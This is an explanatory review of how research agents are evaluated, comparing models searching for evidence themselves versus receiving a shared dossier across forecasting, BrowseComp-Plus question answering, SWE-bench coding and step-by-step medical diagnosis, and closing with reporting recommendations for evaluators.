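The topics where evidence helps also differ between studies. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) compares models with and without up to ten short news extracts per question. The extracts sometimes helped in finance and sports, but hurt in entertainment and technology. In FABench, models with both sources gained most in technology and culture. Short extracts may have left out the official pages that FABench's agents found on the web. The older study also seems to have only about 25 questions per category,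 since every accuracy it lists is a multiple of 4%.

More evidence can hurt weaker models in particular. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), small DeepSeek R1 models received either the latest news item on a question or the full sequence of items. The full sequence did not consistently improve their forecasts and often moved them in the wrong direction. A test that used one of these models as the fixed forecaster could therefore rank thorough research below a single news item.

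### A direct test of web research

Deep Research Bench gives more direct evidence about research because its tasks don't involve forecasting. The original version by Bosse and colleagues had 89 tasks in eight categories, and the current one has 169. According to Epoch AI, each agent could take at most 50 actions per attempt and received a score between 0 and 1.

FutureSearch's leaderboard includes the following results from June 2026.

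| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.537 | 0.548 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.514 | 0.553 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.502 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.498 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | 0.478 |
| GPT-5 | 0.496 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.351 | not listed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.487 | 0.540 |

Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.075 at high effort and by 0.069 at low effort, so the effort setting doesn't explain its lead. At low effort, Opus took an estimated 73 seconds per task and still scored higher than Gemini did at high effort, which took 187 seconds. This agrees with the April reading that Opus was the better researcher.

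It is weaker evidence about the size of the advantage, because the leaderboard gives no margins of error. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is only a guess, each average has a margin of error of about 0.06. The margin for the difference could be smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks. Scores also change between updates. In February, FutureSearch reported 0.531 for Opus 4.6 at low effort, 0.017 higher than in June.

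The tasks also differ from forecasting because each has an answer that someone has already established, whereas a forecaster has to guess which facts will decide an unresolved event. An agent could be excellent at finding a known figure and still never think to connect a Brazilian recycling bill with a climate summit. The score also depends on the final answer, so it partly measures judgment about which source to believe. A lead of 0.075 on these tasks can't be converted into a gain in Brier score.

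The other rows suggest that research ability varies within a model family. The newer Opus 4.8 scored 0.051 below Opus 4.6 at high effort. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort and much better at low effort. GPT-5 got worse with more effort, while GPT-5.5 improved by 0.053. FutureSearch suggests that extra deliberation doesn't help when the difficulty lies in finding information.

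### Does an agent's own reading help?

Research should give an agent an advantage over someone who sees only a short summary of its work. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with experiments in AI research. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, with access to the papers' code and a literature search. They proposed 415 small experiments and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Other agents then ran the experiments.

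For comparison, a fresh copy of the same model answered the same forecasting questions using only the original paper and the short descriptions of the experiments. It saw neither the code nor the first copy's reasoning, and it couldn't search. This reverses the same-evidence test by keeping the judging model fixed and changing the evidence.

The agents that had done the reading scored 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the fresh copies (95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). Both did better than a forecast based on how often experiments on the other papers passed, which scored 0.240. The average forecast of all six models as outside readers scored 0.179, better than the agents' own forecasts.

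A model with better judgment can forecast more accurately from less evidence. On the experiments that Claude Fable 5.1 designed, Fable scored 0.222 (lower is better) after doing its own research. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.187 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.186 using only the paper and the experiment descriptions.

Reading may still have helped. The interval allows for an advantage of 0.021, almost as large as the 0.022 that Opus 4.6 lost in April when it switched from its own research to the dossiers. Each description also had to be complete enough for another agent to run the experiment, so it may have contained most of what the first agent had learned. In half of the setups, a team did the work, and the team leader who made the forecasts had no tools and relied on colleagues' drafts. A forecasting dossier may leave out more of the useful detail, because nobody has to carry out a plan from it.

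### Recent knowledge as an aid to search

A model's training can also affect its research. An agent whose training data covers the pending bills and the relevant officials can search for them by name, while one with older training data may use its first searches to find out what has changed. FutureSearch raises this possibility for Bench to the Future 3, whose questions date from late April and May 2026.

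| Model and effort setting, where listed | End of training knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | May 2026 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | January 2026 | 0.132 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | April 2026 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | February 2026 | 0.137 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra high | likely November 2025 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | January 2026 | 0.142 |
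| GLM-5.3-Flash | likely June 2025 | 0.149 |
| GLM-5.3 | likely July 2025 | 0.149 |

Models with more recent knowledge tended to do better, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. But newer models are usually better in other ways too, and the models' effort settings differed. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-6 Astra by 0.003 even though its knowledge ended three months earlier, but that difference is too small to be significant.

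Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by 0.011 at the same effort setting. To check whether Opus 5 already knew the outcomes, FutureSearch asked it about five hard-to-guess events from May 2026, and it got none right. Its usable knowledge seemed to fade around March. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most other models, and the main sources behind its largest wins were available to every agent.

If more recent knowledge had improved Opus 5's searches, its lead should have been largest on the earliest questions, which are closest in time to what it had learned. The lead was about constant, or slightly larger on later questions. But the questions span only a few weeks, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

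FutureSearch found that most of Opus 5's largest wins were correct "no" forecasts on questions with a deadline, and it takes this as a sign of research skill. But good judgment would produce the same pattern, because a model that gives promised events a low probability will do well on such questions even if it finds the same pages as its rivals.

Recent knowledge can also replace research. Anthropic says Opus 5.5's training knowledge ends in June 2026, just before FABench's forecast date of July 1. The model was the most accurate without tools and made the fewest tool calls when it had them. But a model that knows a fact won't necessarily search for it, as Opus 4.6's first run on the Brazilian bill suggests.

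A complementary test could isolate the effect of a news briefing on search. An older model would research each question twice, once with a briefing on recent news and once without, and a separate model would make a forecast from each set of notes. The forecasting model would have to see the briefing both times, so that the briefing could improve the score only by leading to better searches.

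## The same test in question answering, software and medicine

Even the best possible dossier leaves the outcome of a forecasting question uncertain, so a bad score on one question doesn't prove bad judgment. Many other tasks for research agents already have an answer, so an experimenter can check beforehand that the dossier contains it. If the model still answers wrongly, it failed to use the evidence it was given.

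### Evidence that contains the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) sorted the errors of question-answering models by whether the text they received held enough information to answer. Larger models such as GPT-4o did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often declined or made something up even when the text was sufficient. By this standard, the evidence for a forecast is almost never sufficient, so a forecaster has to express its doubt through the probability it gives.

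Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, write a research agent's accuracy as a product:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

This leaves out answers that a model gets right from memory. With R for the event that the agent found sufficient evidence, the full version is:

P(correct) = P(R) × P(correct | R) + P(not R) × P(correct | not R)

Giving a model sufficient evidence sets P(R) to 1, so an experimenter can directly measure how well the model uses it. This result may differ from an agent's success rate on questions where it found the evidence itself, because those questions are probably easier.

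Someone has to know the answer to confirm that a dossier contains it. In question answering, benchmark builders can safely start from the answer and find the pages that support it, but in forecasting, a dossier compiled this way would leak the outcome.

### BrowseComp-Plus

The main benchmark of this kind is *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Its questions come from OpenAI's BrowseComp and have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives several obscure clues about a person or a work.

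Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it list web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages supported every clue and were together enough to answer the question. They kept 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. About half of these documents are "gold" documents, which contain the final answer. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that Google returned for parts of each question. The resulting fixed corpus has 100,195 documents.

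GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it searched this corpus with a good search engine, and 93.5% when it was given all the evidence documents. Human reviewers confirmed that the documents contained the answers to the 54 questions it still got wrong. The open model Qwen3-32B went from 10.4% to 83.3%, and 50 of its 139 remaining errors happened because the documents were too long for it to read. The gap between the two models shrank from 25 points to 10, so most of GPT-4.1's lead came from search.

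Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three newer models in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. They also used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence, so that each question's documents were in one of 12 languages, including English. About a twelfth of the questions kept their English documents, and all the questions themselves stayed in English. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

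| Model | English evidence, searching | English evidence, given | Translated evidence, searching | Translated evidence, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 | 90.4 | 11.9 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 94.7 | 15.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 | 93.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 |

With English evidence, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B swap first place between the two conditions, but both gaps are under one point and could easily be chance. With translated evidence, Qwen3.6 leads in both conditions. Its lead of 3.9 points when the models receive the evidence is probably real, because the margin of error for such a difference on 830 questions is at most about 3 points. So the two models are about equally good at using English evidence, but Qwen3.6 is better when the evidence is in other languages. A ranking based on one kind of dossier may not hold for another, even when both contain the answer.

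### The effect of the search engine

Because the corpus is fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search engine and nothing else. They compared BM25, an older method that matches documents to a query by their words, with Qwen3-Embed-8B, a language model that matches them by meaning.

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-Embed-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
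| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

The top three keep their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fourth to eighth and Claude Sonnet 4 rises from eighth to fourth. With either search engine, the gap between these two models is larger than chance would usually produce. An evaluator who used only one search engine would have been confident about which model is the better research agent, but would have reached the opposite conclusion with the other engine.

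A search engine built for agents makes an even larger difference. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes the agent's reasoning as input along with its query. The agent Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 34.0% of the questions with BM25, 50.7% with Qwen3-Embed-8B and 66.3% with the new engine. Two other agents made similar gains. With each engine, the three agents scored within about 3 points of each other, so the choice of engine mattered around ten times as much as the choice of agent.

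Even BM25 can do much better when set up differently. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tuned it for long documents, let it return up to 1,000 results and gave agents separate tools for searching, browsing the results and reading. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, while the cost of the full test fell from $400 to $95. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% with the same setup.

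These figures all depend on a corpus built around the questions. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million general web pages, making the corpus almost 100 times larger, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better search engine fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that a larger corpus would not change the rankings, but they tested only two models, both weak. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents, which is closer to searching the web.

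### Evidence that agents find but don't use

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search engine and software. They counted a wrong answer as a retrieval gap if no gold document had appeared in the agent's search results, and as a utilization gap otherwise.

Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the agents and 48% for the other, Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but Kimi more often failed with a gold document in its results. A developer could not have told from accuracy alone which of the two needed better search.

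On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the rest 2.2%. Liu and Zhu also gave the evidence to a separate model, GPT-4o, which answered 87.5% correctly. This is close to the shared-evidence test, but GPT-4o was not one of the six agents. The result suggests how accurate an agent with perfect search and GPT-4o's reading ability could be, but not how well each agent reads.

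*SearchAuditor* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes only 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never retrieved and 77.2% to how the agent handled the evidence it had, for example by losing track of a candidate answer or ignoring a condition in the question. Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word in only 25% of all failures, so in at least half of all failures the agent mishandled its evidence without having retrieved the exact answer. Liu and Zhu's rule would count many of those as retrieval gaps. An agent that drops the right candidate too early never searches for the page that would confirm it, so the same failure can be described as mishandled evidence or as missing evidence.

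"Retrieved" can also mean several things. Hsu and colleagues recorded separately which documents the search engine ranked, which the agent saw an excerpt of, and which it opened or cited. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 95% of the gold documents were in the rankings, but the agent saw excerpts of only 60% and opened or cited 46%. Counting every ranked document as retrieved would make Haiku appear very good at searching but very bad at reading. Evidence can also be lost earlier, inside the search system. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced supporting passages through a system that filters and shortens its results, and 42.7% of the passages the system had considered never reached the agent.

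An agent can also have the right page in its results and not open it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models about facts that had changed after their training. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had become CEO five months earlier.

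In a controlled version, Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same ten stored search results for each fact. Gemma-4-31b answered without opening a page 65% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b did so 3% of the time. On a set of outdated claims about sports, three of the models also received the relevant Wikipedia page directly.

| Model | Outdated claims accepted when searching | Outdated claims accepted when given the page |
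|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no pages in any of its 14 failures, so its problem was research. Qwen accepted eight outdated claims even though the current page was in its prompt, which is a failure of judgment. Counting both kinds of failure as "unused evidence" would hide this difference.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and put the page containing the answer first in its search results. The agents often didn't open it. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage directly into the prompt, Qwen3.5's accuracy was 51 points higher than with an irrelevant passage, and Nemotron's was 22 points higher. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron still kept searching until its budget ran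 out and gave no answer. These tests covered only about 25 questions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

In a larger experiment without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer, with and without a confident statement of the model's own earlier wrong answer. The statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16 points. When the wrong answer came from a user who insisted on it, Nemotron lost 33 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 13. A forecasting dossier that reveals its author's conclusion might also lower some judging models' accuracy more than others'.

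### Filtering the evidence

In *DeepResearch-Slice*, the January 2026 paper that is the source of the formula above, Lu and colleagues tried to improve how a model uses evidence without changing the search. They trained a small component to mark the passages most likely to contain the answer. A program then copied only those passages for the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose parameters they left unchanged.

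Average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Two of the sets had also supplied training data for the component, but average accuracy on the other four rose almost as much, from 20.7% to 33.6%. This is good evidence that irrelevant text makes a small model less accurate. Lu and colleagues also write that leading models such as GPT-5 miss answers that are in their context. They report that accuracy fell in a pilot test as they added more distracting text, but they give no figures.

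Giving every model the filtered passages would mostly remove the differences in how well the models ignore irrelevant text. The comparison would be cleaner, but less informative about models that have to read ordinary search results.

### Agents that stop making progress

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, an August 2026 paper by Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, followed seven agents step by step on BrowseComp-Plus and two other collections, one of them legal. After each search, the researchers asked a copy of the agent for its best answer so far, while the original continued unaffected. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the agents were close to their final accuracy after several steps, then kept searching with little benefit and increasingly retrieved pages they had already seen. Only GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DeepResearch kept improving gradually.

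Soudani and colleagues then added a controller that tracks how many of a question's conditions the agent has covered, how many retrieved documents are new, and how much the queries vary. At each step, it lets the agent continue, suggests a different query or makes it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, this reduced the number of searches by 14 on average and raised accuracy by about 3 points. Tongyi-DeepResearch's accuracy rose the most, from 37.9% to 47.9%, with fewer than half as many searches. The ranking of the seven agents did not change.

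The controller runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is probably stronger than some of the agents, so part of the gain may come from Claude's queries rather than from stopping at the right time. Asking for provisional answers could still be useful in forecasting, because it would show whether an agent's later searches make its probability more accurate or only change it.

### Answers from memory

A model may also answer correctly without using the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models without tools correctly answered 20% to 45% of BrowseComp's questions in at least one of four attempts. When the researchers removed every supporting document from BrowseComp-Plus and let the models search the rest, the average success rate fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. Searching had led the models away from correct answers they could have given from memory.

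This helps to explain why agents that found no gold document in Liu and Zhu's study almost never answered correctly, even though the models know many of the answers. It also means that a model's score when given the evidence may partly reflect memory. LiveBrowseComp reduces this problem with 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With search, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp and ranked in a different order.

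### Software: giving the model the right files

Coding benchmarks can separate finding a fault from repairing it. In *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model receives a problem report from a real software project and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. The benchmark's creators know which files the developers edited to solve the problem. If they give the model those files, it only has to make the repair.

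Claude 2 did best in both conditions of the original tests, solving 1.96% of the tasks when BM25 chose the files and 4.8% when given the right ones. Even with the files cut down to the areas around the edited lines, it solved only about 6%. Finding the right files was an obstacle, but models in 2023 could rarely make the repair even when they had them.

By 2025, models had become much better at both. In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), Jiang, Ruan and colleagues removed the search tools and put as much of the project as would fit into the model's prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the relevant files and Claude 3.7 made the repair, the two solved 48.6%, about 11 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. This suggests that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the right files more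 often than it could fix them. But Claude also had less text to read, which may explain some of the improvement.

A model given the right files may still lack evidence it needs. Software developers who reviewed a sample of SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI in 2024 marked 38% as having an unclear problem description, which could leave a model guessing what the tests require. The project's own fix may also depend on code in files that the fix didn't change.

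Memory is a problem here too. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), gave models only the problem description, without any code or list of files. The models named the faulty file in up to 76% of cases from the benchmark, but in at most 53% of cases from other projects. A model that remembers where the fault is gains little from being given the file, so the small gap between the two conditions would wrongly suggest that it is good at searching code.

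For the newest models, the choice of tools may matter less than it did for older ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard coding tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code software. The model solved between 34 and 37 tasks in every setting, including one without file-editing tools, one without a command line and one with a year-old version of the software. With only 45 tasks, the margin of error on each result is more than 10 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The model also had to find the fault itself in every setting.

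### Medicine: complete cases and step-by-step diagnosis

Medical exam questions usually give a patient's symptoms, history and test results together and ask for the diagnosis, much as the shared dossier gives every model the same evidence. A doctor seeing a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, just as a model doing its own research has to decide what to look for.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models in two ways on the hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. In one test, the models received all the relevant information at once. In the other, they had to request physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans. All three models that took both tests scored 11 to 14 points lower when they had to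 gather the information, and their ranking didn't change. The complete records held enough evidence for physicians to do significantly better than the models. These were open models from 2023, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues turned 2,000 written cases into conversations. One language model acted as the doctor, and another played the patient, using the case description to answer questions. GPT-4 and the three other models they tested as doctors diagnosed less accurately from the conversation than from the written case. The patient model had all the facts, but the doctor model had to ask for them.

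*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the best-known test of step-by-step diagnosis. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with a short description of the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. Each visit and test adds to the cost. A second language model has the full case file and reveals only what the first one requests. If the file has no result for a test, the second model makes up one that fits the case.

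| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's system | 80% | $2,396 |

Microsoft's system has o3 play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and question the cost. This barely changed o3's accuracy but cut the cost by about 70%, so most of the improvement was in choosing which evidence to collect, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. The physicians could not consult colleagues, reference works or search engines, so their 20% accuracy is a poor estimate of what doctors achieve in practice.

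The main results cover only the step-by-step condition, so they don't show how many cases o3 would have solved with the full file, or whether GPT-4o's 30-point disadvantage comes from ordering the wrong tests or from misinterpreting the results. Earlier studies tested other models on complete cases from the same journal, but they used different cases and scoring rules, so their scores aren't comparable. Giving each model the complete file for the same 304 cases would answer both questions.

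### What evaluators should report

An evaluator who compares agents should first say exactly which tools the agents used, because changing the search engine alone can reverse the order of two models. The report should state the engine and its settings, the number of results per search, the length of each excerpt and whether agents could open full pages. It should also describe the software that runs the model. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) defines the "system" it evaluates as a model together with the code and prompts that manage its context and tools.

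The budget includes the limits on searches, time and text, and what happens when an agent reaches them. In Liu and Zhu's test, Tongyi-DeepResearch gave no answer on 38% of the questions, mostly because it reached the text limit. It scored 52.2% overall but 84.1% on the questions it answered, which were probably easier. DeepStress therefore counts wrong answers, refusals, exhausted budgets and badly formatted answers separately. Accuracy should be reported with the average cost, as it is in Microsoft's test.

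Readers need to know who collected the supplied evidence, when they collected it, and whether they knew the answer. They also need to know whether anyone checked that the evidence was sufficient, and whether the models received full documents, extracts or a summary. In forecasting, nobody can confirm that a dossier is sufficient, but the evaluator can at least publish the dossiers and their collection dates, and state whether they contain other people's forecasts.

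Each model should then answer the same questions twice, once with its own search and once with the supplied evidence. A third run, without search or evidence, shows how well the model answers from its training alone. The reasoning setting and the prompt, apart from its instructions about tools, should stay the same. Any claim that one model beats another, or that their ranking changes between conditions, needs a paired confidence interval for the difference.
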